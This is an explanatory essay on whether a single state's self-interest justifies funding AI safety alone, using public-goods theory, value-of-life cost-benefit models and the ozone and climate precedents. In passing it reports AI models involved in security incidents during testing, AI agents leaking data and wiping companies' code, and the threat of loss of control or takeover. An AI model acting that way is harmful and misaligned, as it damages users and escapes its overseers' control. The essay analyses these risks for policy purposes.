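# National self-interest as a reason for one state to fund AI safety alone

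## What it means for self-interest to be enough

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. The companies that build the systems do much of this work, and governments pay for some of it. If one country finds a better way to keep an AI system under control, people in other countries are often safer too, including those whose governments spent nothing.

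AI safety is awkward for a single state to fund. Suppose a finance ministry is asked to fund it while the states it considers rivals are paying nothing and show no sign of starting. The ministry has to decide whether the spending is worth it for its own population, whatever the others do.

Real budgets are less stark than this, but ministers do appeal to national self-interest. In October 2026 Britain's finance ministry, HM Treasury, announced an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most powerful AI models before their release, and argued that British people would benefit. Its *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) quotes the Chancellor, John Healey, promising an approach that "defends our national interest", and presents security as a condition for economic growth.

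### What the money buys

Three kinds of measure matter here. Safety research is the search for ways to build AI systems that do what people intend, and to notice when they don't. Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Compute controls are rules on who may buy, hold or use large amounts of AI computing power. Their cost includes sales lost by the state's own firms as well as any government spending.

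The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as disruption to jobs. Its "malfunctions" category ranges from ordinary unreliability to loss of human control. A state might value preventing those two very differently, so it helps to separate them and speak of misuse, accidents and loss of control.

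Misuse is the easiest to illustrate. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Britain's work and pensions ministry suffered a cyberattack in late November 2026, and that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee there was evidence that AI had assisted it. Accidents can happen without an attacker. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News, October 2026) reported that models from the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic had been part of security incidents during testing.

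Loss of control would mean a powerful system pursuing aims that people don't share, outside meaningful human control. According to The Straits Times, the AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. This warning is about the safety methods and doesn't show how likely loss of control is.

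These harms also differ in whom they affect. An attack on a British ministry mostly hurts people in Britain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls loss of control a public cost because it threatens both the country that built the system and its rival.

### Counting only the benefits at home

Economists call something a public good if its benefits reach everyone, whether or not they paid, and if sharing does not use them up. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate as an example. A satellite network is not a public good because, although many people can use it at once, its owner can shut them out.

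Safety spending produces some benefits that other states share and some that stay mostly at home. Britain's AI Security Institute published test results showing that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, match the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. (Anyone can download an open model; the developer of a closed one keeps it on its own servers.) The Chinese government can read these results for free. Had the institute kept them to itself, Britain would have kept more of the benefit. The same British package puts £70 million into a centre that will look for weak points in the country's infrastructure and economy, and most of that protection should stay in Britain.

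Free-riding means spending less than one otherwise would because others' spending already provides the benefit. A government free-rides if it reads the institute's results and cancels its own planned testing laboratory, but not if it benefits from the results without ever having wanted a laboratory.

A spillover is any effect of one state's spending on others, and it may help or harm the state that paid. If engineers in a rival country adopt a British safety technique and their systems become easier to control, people in Britain are safer. If the technique also helps the rival field a more capable system sooner, Britain may be worse off. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), certain safety advances give little competitive edge, much like the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. Blomquist and colleagues are more cautious because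 some safety work also makes AI systems more capable. Even if states have a common interest in sharing results, that doesn't determine who will pay to produce them.

The domestic benefit test compares a measure's full cost to one state with the benefits to that state's own population. Gains to foreigners don't count in themselves, but foreigners' responses do if they affect that population. If Britain applies the test, a rival's safer systems therefore count as a benefit to Britain, and any advantage the rival gains over Britain counts as a loss.

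There is a case for using such a narrow standard. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley defend higher spending against nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters while counting only the interests of people alive now, and they focus on the risk to US citizens. They think an argument from the value of all future generations goes too far, because it would have governments demand extreme sacrifices from living people for minuscule reductions in the risk of extinction, which democracies would not accept. Cost-benefit analysis, by contrast, is already a standard government tool, so a finance ministry can apply it to AI without first adopting a new moral view.

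The self-interest test is hard to pass because it doesn't count preventing deaths abroad as a benefit, and most of the people a global catastrophe would kill live outside any given country. A measure that fails the test may still be worth taking for the world's sake.

### Why not leave it to the companies?

A ministry might reply that the firms building AI should pay to make it safe, and to some extent they do. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that safety and product quality overlap, so a firm that stopped its models from presenting invented claims as fact would win customers. But preventing a rare catastrophe, which will probably not happen this year, gives a firm no reliable advantage, and firms competing for market share need an advantage this year.

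Exploratory research has the further problem that the firm pays for it up front and its competitors then learn from the findings. One firm's conduct can also affect its competitors' reputations. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the whole American nuclear industry suffered because the public did not distinguish much between careful and careless operators. An AI firm that cuts corners likewise keeps all the savings but bears only part of the resulting damage.

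The mechanisms are more convincing than the evidence of how large they are. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, cites reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. A survey of opinion cannot show how much spending would be right. The nuclear case also provides some counterevidence, because American operators went on to set up a body that inspected their plants and raised standards across the industry, though it was backed by federal regulators who could revoke licences.

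A government has a better reason to fund AI safety than any one firm does, because it can count the gains to all its residents, whichever company's systems they use. But other countries benefit too, so the government has roughly the same problem as a firm whose competitors benefit from its spending, which is that it pays the whole cost and gets only part of the gain.

### When one state gains enough to pay

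A state's own share of the benefit can be enough to justify paying the full cost of a project. The economist Mancur Olson used the term "privileged group" for a group in which at least one member gains enough to provide some of a public good alone. Suppose a safety project costs 10 and is worth 12 to state A, 5 to state B and 3 to state C. The project can't be done in part, and all three states benefit once it exists.

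| State | Gain from the project | Result if it pays 10 alone | Result if it pays 15 alone | Result if another state pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | +2 | −3 | +12 |
| B | 5 | −5 | −10 | +5 |
| C | 3 | −7 | −12 | +3 |

At a cost of 10, A should pay. It ends up 2 better off than it would be without the project, and it needs no treaty to get there. An official in A might complain that B comes out 5 ahead and C 3 ahead without contributing anything. This is true, and it may well be unfair, but it has no bearing on the domestic benefit test. A's alternative to a profit of 2 is nothing. (Strictly, B and C aren't even free-riding, since neither would have paid 10 for the project anyway.)

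If the cost rises to 15 and the gains stay the same, A would lose 3 by paying alone, so it refuses, and so do the others. Yet the three states together would gain 20, so they forgo a surplus of 5.

The general condition is short. Let *G* be the gain to all states together, *s* one state's share of that gain, and *c* the cost. The state benefits from paying alone when

*s* × *G* > *c*.

A's share is 12 out of 20, or 60 percent, so A will pay for any project that costs less than 60 percent of its total value to everyone. A state that collected only 5 percent of the gain would pay only for a project worth more than twenty times its cost.

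A smaller coalition is a middle option between one state paying alone and a deal among everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that some subgroup will often gain enough to cover the whole cost by itself. Here A and B together gain 17, so they could cover a cost of 15 without C, for example with A paying 11 and B paying 4. But they would have to agree on the split, and they could not punish C for staying out by dropping the project, because that would also hurt them.

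A privileged group can still fail to get its public good. If the project were worth 12 to B as well, either state would profit by paying 10 alone but would profit more if the other paid, so both might wait. With the original numbers, A has no reason to wait because B will certainly pay nothing.

Blomquist and colleagues suggest that states may act as a privileged group on AI safety, for instance when a great power sets and enforces standards mainly for its own purposes and other countries also benefit. They caution that uncoordinated moves by great powers can also intensify the race between them, which would reduce the benefit.

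The example so far assumes that B's gain does A no harm, but between rivals it might. If every unit that B gains sets A back by half a unit, the project is worth only 9.5 to A, and A should no longer pay 10 for it. B's use of the project could also make A safer, which would raise the project's value to A. A state with rivals therefore needs to know both how much a project protects it and what the others will do with it.

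### Three claims that sound alike

Arguments about whether self-interest is "enough" tend to go wrong because people use the word for different claims. They may mean that self-interest justifies a particular project, that it justifies as much spending as would be best for all states together, or that it will in fact lead a government to act.

To see how these differ, suppose A considers both versions of the example as separate projects, one costing 10 and the other 15, each worth 12 to A, 5 to B and 3 to C. A's self-interest justifies funding the cheaper project but not the more expensive one, even though the three states together would benefit from funding both. A's parliament may not vote to fund either project, even when self-interest justifies it.

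Blomquist and colleagues describe how free-riding pushes total investment in safety below the level that would be best for society. If that is right, states acting separately will spend too little between them. A pessimist can overlook that a given state may still gain by spending, as A plainly does with its profit of 2. Optimists make the reverse mistake when they take one country's good reason to fund one programme as proof that the world can manage without agreements, even though the project that costs 15 remains unfunded.

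Whether a government will act is a separate question. Roussel and colleagues, who study when a halt to the most advanced AI development would be in a state's interest, note that a policy can serve that interest and still be unfeasible, for example because nobody can verify that others are keeping to an agreement. They also observe that governments act on the cost of disaster as they perceive it, which may be far from the real cost. Electoral motives matter too, so a project can pass the test easily and still get no money. Ministers also sometimes pay for things that do their own population little good. The £120 million therefore proves that the British government was willing to act, but not that the spending passes the test.

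Five weeks after that announcement, the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), reported Burnham's call for nations to unite urgently behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI. He wants a deal among the G-20 countries in 2027. Britain could still have been right to pay alone, because it may have enough reason to fund its own institute but far too little to buy, by itself, the degree of control over AI that would suit everyone. Whether this is so depends on the British equivalent of A's 12, a number that the example assumed but a finance ministry would have to estimate.

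## How a state values the harm it avoids at home

To calculate its own version of A's 12, a finance ministry needs to know how much harm a safety project would prevent and how much money preventing that harm is worth. Governments have a routine method for valuing deaths in money. But nobody can reliably estimate how much harm an AI safety project would prevent, and this uncertainty causes most of the disagreement about how much to spend.

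### The value of a statistical life

The usual method uses the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the total people would pay for small cuts in their risk of death that add up to one expected life saved. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $7 million to prevent an average of one death, so their VSL is $7 million. The figure doesn't measure what a person is worth or how much money anyone would accept to die.

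Economists estimate the $700 by asking people or by observing their choices. As Shulman and Thornley explain, US agencies rely mainly on wages. Risky jobs pay more than similar safe ones, and the difference shows how much workers want for taking the extra risk. European agencies tend to ask people. For 2021, the US Department of Transportation's main figure was $11.8 million, in a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. The Environmental Protection Agency's was about $12.2 million.

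Suppose a new rule on lorry brakes would cost $500 million and prevent 100 deaths. At $7 million per life, the benefit is $700 million, so the rule passes a cost-benefit test. If it would prevent only 60 deaths, the benefit is $420 million and the rule fails. Agencies also give less weight to benefits that come later. The White House office that oversees federal regulation has told agencies to use discount rates of 3 and 7 percent a year. At 7 percent, a dollar of benefit ten years from now counts as 51 cents today.

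### From a tenth of a point to $646 billion

Shulman and Thornley apply this method to a package of US government measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They call an event a global catastrophe if it kills at least 5 billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of at least 17 percent over the century, or about 1.85 percent over the next decade if the risk stays constant. An American alive today would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

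Most of the package is for pandemics. It includes about $176 billion for biodefence plans from the Biden administration's 2023 budget and $122 billion for a network that would watch waterways and wastewater for dangerous pathogens. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and the same for nuclear risk. The items add up to about $320 billion, but they use $400 billion in their calculation to be safe.

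| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of a global catastrophe this decade | Shulman and Thornley's judgement | 0.1 percentage points |
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 0.1 × 5/9, since at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people would die | 0.055 points |
| Expected American lives saved | 0.055 percent of 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value if the benefit came at once | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
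| Value if the benefit comes in ten years | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |
| Cost of the package | Upper estimate | $400 billion |

The package's benefits exceed its cost by $246 billion, even though the table uses the lowest VSL in the Transportation Department's range and the higher of the two discount rates. The calculation also puts the full cost on the first day and the whole benefit at the end of the decade. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more likely than 0.1, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. With the main VSL and a 3 percent discount rate as well, the benefits would be more than 20 times the cost. Leaving out Americans who aren't born yet reduces the $646 billion to about $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

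A health ministry might be harder to convince. Health agencies often put a price on a year of life in good health instead of on a whole life. At $100,000 a year, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth about $412 billion, barely more than the package costs. At $50,000, a threshold that American researchers often cite, it is worth about half that, so the package would have to cut the risk by more to justify its cost. Shulman and Thornley reply that nobody has updated the $50,000 figure for inflation or rising incomes since the mid-1990s, and that it never had much justification. Their point about inflation seems right to me, but a ministry that uses such a threshold for cancer drugs would need a reason to drop it for catastrophes.

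Shulman and Thornley also consider a measure that would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points for $1 trillion. On these cautious figures, it would be too expensive for the United States alone, but a coalition that split the bill should still fund it.

### The smallest effect that would justify $10 billion

The estimate of 0.1 points covers the whole package, so it doesn't show whether the AI item is worth its $10 billion. The same figures can be used to calculate a break-even risk reduction, the fall in the probability of a harm at which a programme's benefits equal its cost, though Shulman and Thornley don't do this. If a reduction of 0.1 points is worth $646 billion, a $10 billion programme breaks even at 10/646 of that reduction. This is about 0.0015 points, or 1 chance in 65,000, and corresponds to about 2,800 expected American lives.

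Other assumptions from their chapter move the threshold, though not by much.

| Assumptions | Value of a 0.1-point cut | Break-even for $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| VSL of $7 million, 7 percent discount rate | $646 billion | 1 in 65,000 |
| The same, counting only Americans alive today | $517 billion | 1 in 52,000 |
| $100,000 per healthy year of life, 7 percent | $412 billion | 1 in 41,000 |
| VSL of $11.8 million, 3 percent | $1.61 trillion | 1 in 161,000 |

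How hard it is to reduce the risk by 1 in 65,000 depends on how large the risk is. Ord's estimate of 10 percent for the century is about 1 percent per decade. If that is right, the programme has to remove 1/650 of the risk from AI. If the risk this decade is 0.01 percent, it has to remove about a sixth, which is a lot to expect for $10 billion. If the risk is below 0.0015 percent, the programme can't be justified on these grounds even if it removes all of the risk.

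The risk estimates are weak. Ord's is one philosopher's judgement. Surveys of AI researchers have given median answers of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, but Shulman and Thornley note that answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in wording. More recent work hasn't settled the matter. In a January 2026 interview with Stanford University's business school, the economist Charles Jones said, "We don't quite know what the risk is" (Stanford GSB, 2026).

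The surveys also cover a harm that the VSL does not price. A 2022 survey that Shulman and Thornley cite asked about human extinction together with "permanent and severe disempowerment". People could survive an AI takeover and still lose all control over their future. A ministry that multiplies the survey figure by the VSL therefore treats every such case as a mass death. The break-even threshold can also be too strict. If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, instead of five people in nine, the threshold would fall to about 1 in 117,000.

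### Jones's model of total spending

A ministry can use a break-even figure to decide whether one programme is worth funding, but not how much to spend altogether. Jones (2025) addresses total spending in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starting from Covid-19. Americans faced a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent and cut back economic activity enough to lose nearly 4 percent of GDP. Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile if the risk from AI is at least as large.

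He admits that the analogy has many limits and that nobody showed 4 percent to be the right amount. A weakness that matters more for AI is that people who stayed home during the pandemic could be fairly sure they were lowering their own risk, whereas a taxpayer who funds AI safety research cannot.

The model itself has one decision-maker with income *y*, who divides it between consumption *c* and spending on safety *x*. A catastrophe may strike once, at the end of a period of about ten years, with a probability *δ* that falls as *x* rises. *V* is the value of life after that point, and *β* discounts it because it lies in the future. The decision-maker chooses *x* to get the highest value of

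*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *βV*, where *c* + *x* = *y*.

Here *u*(*c*) is the enjoyment that comes from consumption now. More safety spending reduces it but makes survival more likely. At the best choice, the last dollar of safety spending costs exactly as much enjoyment today as it adds in expected future life. Jones rearranges this condition (the first-order condition) so that the ratio of safety spending to consumption is a product of three factors:

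*x* / *c* = *η* × *δ* × *v*.

The effectiveness of spending, *η*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. *δ* is the risk that remains, and *v* is the value of future life in years of consumption. For a rough lower bound, Jones takes *η* as 0.01 and *δ* as 1 percent. He gets a *v* of about 180 by dividing the value of a statistical life, $10 million, by yearly consumption per person, $56,000. The product of the three is 0.018, so safety spending should be at least 1.8 percent of consumption.

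For the full model, he has to specify how spending reduces risk. His baseline assumes a 1 percent risk with no spending. No amount of money can remove half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. With these numbers, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. If only a fifth of the risk is removable, the best choice drops to 5.9 percent of GDP a year.

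Because he doesn't know the true values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including risks from 0 to 2 percent. The best share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In about a third of the runs it was zero. His condition for spending nothing is, approximately,

*ξ* × *T* × *WTP* < 1,

where *ξ* is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, *T* is the number of years, and *WTP* is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, as a multiple of yearly GDP. In the baseline this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so some spending is worthwhile. If the starting risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the product would be 0.3 and the best choice would be to spend nothing.

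These results are hard to accept. By Jones's figures, eliminating all the removable risk is worth 60 percent of one year's GDP. Yet in the baseline, people spend 158 percent of a year's GDP over the decade to eliminate two-thirds of that risk, a benefit worth about 40 percent. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version, which uses ten years of spending to calculate how far the risk falls but weighs only one year's cost against the value of life.

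If the cost covers all ten years too, *T* drops out of the condition. The baseline product falls from 3 to about 0.3, and the best level of spending becomes zero. The corrected equations can still support large spending. With a starting risk of 5 percent and everything else unchanged, they give about 8 percent of GDP a year. But the result depends far more on the size of the risk and the effectiveness of spending than is apparent from Jones's headline figures. The same caution applies to the figure from his modelling that Stanford GSB reported in January 2026, which was at least 1 percent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

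Jones calls his calculation "selfish" because it puts no value on future generations, not because it represents national self-interest. The model has a single payer and no foreign states, so it leaves out others whose spending the payer could wait for, rivals who could gain from the payer's spending, and risks that arise abroad, out of the payer's reach. A state that applies the domestic benefit test has to deal with all three.

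### How much risk a dollar removes

Shulman and Thornley use a value for a life similar to Jones's, but the two papers make very different assumptions about how much risk spending can remove. The table shows how much risk $10 billion would remove under each paper's assumptions, taking US GDP as $31 trillion.

| Assumption | Risk removed per $10 billion |
|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate, averaged over the package | 0.0125 points |
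| Shulman and Thornley's minimum, averaged over the package | 0.0025 points |
| Break-even at a VSL of $7 million and a 7 percent discount rate | 0.0015 points |
| Jones's baseline, for the first $10 billion | 0.0001 points |

The programme passes on Shulman and Thornley's minimum but misses by a factor of about 14 on Jones's baseline. Neither figure is a measurement, and the comparison is a little unfair to both. Shulman and Thornley's package includes nuclear and pandemic measures, which may achieve more per dollar than AI research. Jones considers what spending a whole year's GDP would achieve and draws a smooth curve from there back to zero, so his model doesn't allow for a few unusually good early projects. The first $10 billion might well do far more than his curve implies.

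Shulman and Thornley defend their minimum with a thought experiment. They imagine a huge number of worlds that fit everything we know about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar and say they lack the space for a full defence. For the AI item alone, the equivalent claim sounds even easier to meet, at 1 world in 65,000. But no one could ever observe a change that small, and the supporters of almost any programme could claim one.

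Expert opinion provides little help with this estimate. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, surveyed 24 US-based experts to find the most promising legal and policy measures against catastrophic AI risk. Their paper, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, describes the effectiveness of such measures as uncertain, despite the many safeguards that governments and companies have tried to set up. A survey like this can rank the options, but it can't show that the best of them removes 0.0015 points of risk. The AI Security Institute's warning in late 2026 that current safety methods have significant limitations also makes the estimate harder, since it suggests both that there is useful work to do and that money may not be enough to do it.

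A sceptic can object to the price as well as the effect. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025), a forum post about Jones's paper, argues for at least a thousandfold increase in spending. One commenter replied that if cost-effectiveness is the standard, the comparison should include charities that save lives for far less than $10 million each. Most of those lives are abroad, so they don't count in the domestic benefit test, but a ministry with $10 billion should still ask whether hospitals or safer roads would save more than 2,800 of its own people. Shulman and Thornley answer that their package saves American lives more cheaply than many transport and environmental rules do. This is true if the package removes 0.1 points of risk, which the sceptic disputes.

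The most serious possibility is that the spending increases the risk. Some safety work also makes AI systems more capable, as Blomquist and colleagues warn, and could lead to dangerous systems sooner. A government might also allow a system that it should have stopped because a test result was reassuring. In Shulman and Thornley's thought experiment, the worlds where the programme causes a catastrophe offset those where it prevents one. If the programme prevents a catastrophe in 3 of every 65,000 worlds and causes one in 2 of every 65,000, its net benefit only just covers its $10 billion cost. If it causes a catastrophe in 3 of every 65,000, it has no net benefit.

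Jones's simulations don't test this possibility, because he lets the effect of spending range from zero upwards. His average of 8.1 percent is also limited because the decision-maker in each run knows how well spending works before choosing how much to spend, while a real government has to choose before it knows.

Shulman and Thornley's general reply to doubts about numbers is that estimates needn't be accurate if the true value only has to exceed some low threshold. This answers a critic who thinks the benefit is a tenth of their estimate, at least for measures with a wide margin, but not one who thinks the benefit is negative. A ministry can better answer the second critic by favouring research that gives little competitive edge, and by paying in stages so that it can stop if the results look bad. Stopping early limits the money at risk, but the ministry can't take back a published technique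 that turns out to help the wrong people.

### Harm short of catastrophe

The pandemic measures in Shulman and Thornley's package can also be justified without forecasting an unprecedented disaster. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so the yearly risk is around 1 percent. Cutting that yearly risk by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost.

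No AI disaster on that scale has been recorded, but the number of smaller ones is growing. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) lists AI agents that leaked sensitive information, disrupted commercial services and wiped companies' code. Jackson expects such incidents to become normal, borrowing the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways with little slack between them. In earlier work, he and his RAND colleague David Frelinger described plausible AI incidents with costs from millions of dollars to billions or more, all well short of a national catastrophe.

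Another RAND study, from March 2026, examines research spending in this broader way. According to a summary on the discussion site Society Speaks (2026), it uses break-even analysis to test whether a major national investment in trustworthy AI could be justified under a range of plausible assumptions about risks, benefits and costs. A ministry using this method can work out what would have to be true for the money to be well spent, without settling on one probability of catastrophe.

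Suppose a government pays $10 billion upfront for a programme to reduce AI incidents that would otherwise cost the country $20 billion a year. At a 7 percent discount rate, the programme breaks even if it prevents about 7 percent of that damage every year for ten years. If the incidents would cost only $2 billion a year, it has to prevent about 71 percent. Both incident costs are invented for the example, but a government could collect real figures from insurers, companies and its own departments, and after a few years it could check whether losses were falling.

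Jackson also argues that a country that adopts advanced AI later but handles its failures better could end up ahead of the country that got there first, because what matters over time is the gain left after subtracting the damage. He supports this with hypothetical scenarios and doesn't estimate how much damage any measure would prevent. He puts more weight on how a country deploys AI than on how developers build it, so his argument supports spending on making hospitals and power grids robust to AI failures more strongly than spending on research into controlling systems that nobody has built yet.

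## Ozone and climate: what happens when only domestic harm is counted

The United States has applied something close to the domestic benefit test to two kinds of global pollution. In the 1980s, American officials estimated that the country would gain from protecting the ozone layer even if no other country helped. For carbon dioxide, the official estimate of harm to Americans has at times been so low that hardly any costly measure could pass the test.

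### Whose losses count

Economists use "standing" to mean whose gains and losses count in a cost-benefit analysis. Suppose an American rule on power stations would prevent $5 million of flood damage in Florida and $95 million in Bangladesh. With domestic standing the benefit is $5 million, and with global standing it is $100 million. If the flood in Bangladesh would also cost a firm in Ohio some sales, that loss counts either way.

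The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to analyze regulations in Circular A-4. Under the 2003 version, *OMB Circular No. A-4, "Regulatory Analysis"* (Bolten, 2003), agencies focused on gains and losses to US citizens and residents and reported effects abroad separately. OMB replaced that version in 2023 with *Issuance of Revised OMB Circular No. A-4, "Regulatory Analysis"*. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new text recommended taking a global view when deciding whose gains and losses to count.

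That change lasted little more than a year. President Trump revoked the executive order that had started the revision (Economic Policy Institute, *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*), and in January 2025 he ordered OMB to bring back the 2003 circular, which is still in force in late 2026.

AI safety research and model testing are spending programmes, not regulations, so they come under a different document, Circular A-94. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) made the same reversal there, withdrawing the 2023 version and restoring the 1992 version. The 1992 text also focuses on American citizens, and its standard discount rate is 7 percent a year. An American official who wants to fund AI safety therefore has to justify it on roughly the terms of the domestic benefit test, however much they value foreigners' lives.

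### The ozone estimates

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which reduces skin cancer by shielding people from ultraviolet light. In 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve the use of CFCs by 1998 and freeze the use of halons, a related group of chemicals.

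In its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated what the treaty was worth to Americans and what they would gain if the United States made the same cuts alone. The economist Scott Barrett reproduced these estimates in his book *Environment and Statecraft*, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein built much of his argument on them in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007).

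| Billions of 1985 dollars | Benefit to Americans | Cost to Americans | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

The EPA estimated that if the United States cut CFCs alone, the benefits would be worth $1,373 billion, or 65 times the cost. The agency projected how fast CFC use would grow without controls, how much ozone would disappear and how many cancers would follow. Without controls, it expected about 3.7 million extra skin cancer deaths among Americans born before 2075, of which cuts by the United States alone would prevent about 1.2 million. It valued each death avoided at $3 million, raised that figure over time as incomes grew, and applied a discount rate of 2 percent a year. Nearly all of the estimated benefit came from better health. Crops, fish and everything else the agency could price came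 to about $20 billion.

A 2 percent discount rate favours a programme whose benefits are spread over more than a century. The EPA also did the calculation at 6 percent, with a life valued at $2 million instead of $3 million. The benefit of acting alone then fell from over a trillion dollars to $19 billion and the cost fell to $5 billion, so the benefit was still almost four times the cost. The higher discount rate caused nearly all of the drop in the benefit, since the lower value of a life reduces it by only a third.

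The agency published this table in August 1988, months after the Senate had approved the treaty, and included the case of acting alone only for comparison, so the table should not be credited with persuading Ronald Reagan to sign. Sunstein gives more weight to an earlier study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which reached a similar conclusion while OMB and the EPA were still arguing about how far to go. He also points out that the United States had already acted alone in 1978, when it banned CFCs in most spray cans. Production of these aerosols fell by nearly 95 percent.

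### Why ozone passed so easily

The harm was large, and officials could count it in American deaths. Preventing it didn't require people to give up much, which kept the cost low. Shoppers had cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half after hearing about the danger, even before the ban. By 1986 chemical companies were making good progress on safe substitutes for other uses. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had called the ozone theory speculative in the 1970s but came to support international limits, probably in part because it expected to sell the replacements. Sunstein reports that the treaty cost even less than the $21 billion forecast.

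The United States also accounted for almost half of the world's CFC use in the mid-1970s, so its own cuts could matter. Other governments had different incentives. Britain exported CFCs, and its government listened closely to the producer Imperial Chemical Industries. The government opposed strict limits until the company also expected to profit from substitutes. Skin cancer from ozone loss mainly threatens light-skinned people, so many developing countries had less to gain. Looser limits and a fund to cover costs helped persuade them to join.

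Even for the United States, acting alone would mostly have delayed the harm. The table's figures for 2050 and 2100 come from Sunstein, and those for 2075 come from the EPA.

| Share of ozone lost by | No controls | United States alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| 2075 | 50% | 27.4% | 1.9% |
| 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

By 2100, growth in other countries' emissions would have cancelled nearly all of the American effort. The gap between acting and not acting may have been larger than one point, because the agency's model capped ozone losses at 50 percent. The delay alone was worth more than a trillion dollars, since several generations of Americans would have lived under a thicker ozone layer. A measure can therefore pass the domestic benefit test without solving the problem.

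In the EPA's table, the treaty was worth a further $2.2 trillion to Americans at no extra cost, because other countries would be making cuts too. The fund for poorer countries started at $400 million. If the United States had paid the full amount and this had persuaded those countries to join, the payment would easily have passed a test that counted only domestic benefits, even though all the money went abroad.

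The same $2.2 trillion was also a reason to be careful about going first. In March 1987, EPA head Lee Thomas warned a congressional subcommittee that controls by the United States alone might reduce the pressure on other countries to agree, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Decision Near on Curbs Against Ozone Depletion*. If he was right, the EPA's table overstates the case for unilateral action, because it compares acting alone with doing nothing. When a treaty is within reach, the alternative to acting alone now is a better chance of acting together.

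### The shrinking price of a ton of carbon

American officials came to the opposite conclusion about climate change, although it looks like the same kind of problem. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 would have required the United States and other rich countries to cut greenhouse gases. Sunstein says that some of the most influential studies of the time projected that the United States would lose from it even if everyone complied. He cites the studies to explain the officials' view, without endorsing them, and acknowledges that critics thought they understated the benefits. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, objected that Sunstein's comparison gives too little weight to how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion. CFCs went into a limited range of products, whereas most of the economy ran on fossil fuels.

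Regulators price the harm using the social cost of carbon, the dollar value of the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. US agencies have used such estimates since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). The Obama administration counted damage worldwide, and by the end of its term the official figure was around $50 a ton. The first Trump administration counted only damage within the United States and got between $1 and $7, depending on the discount rate. Under President Biden, the EPA counted worldwide damage again, used newer models and a lower discount rate, and raised the figure to $190.

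A rule that cuts emissions at a cost of $40 a ton passes a cost-benefit test if the damage from each ton is valued at $50, the global figure, but fails if it is valued at $7, the domestic one. In 2018 the Interior Department relied on a domestic value when it repealed most of a rule on methane leaks from oil and gas wells on public land. A federal court in California struck down the repeal in 2020, partly because it found no good justification for leaving out harm abroad.

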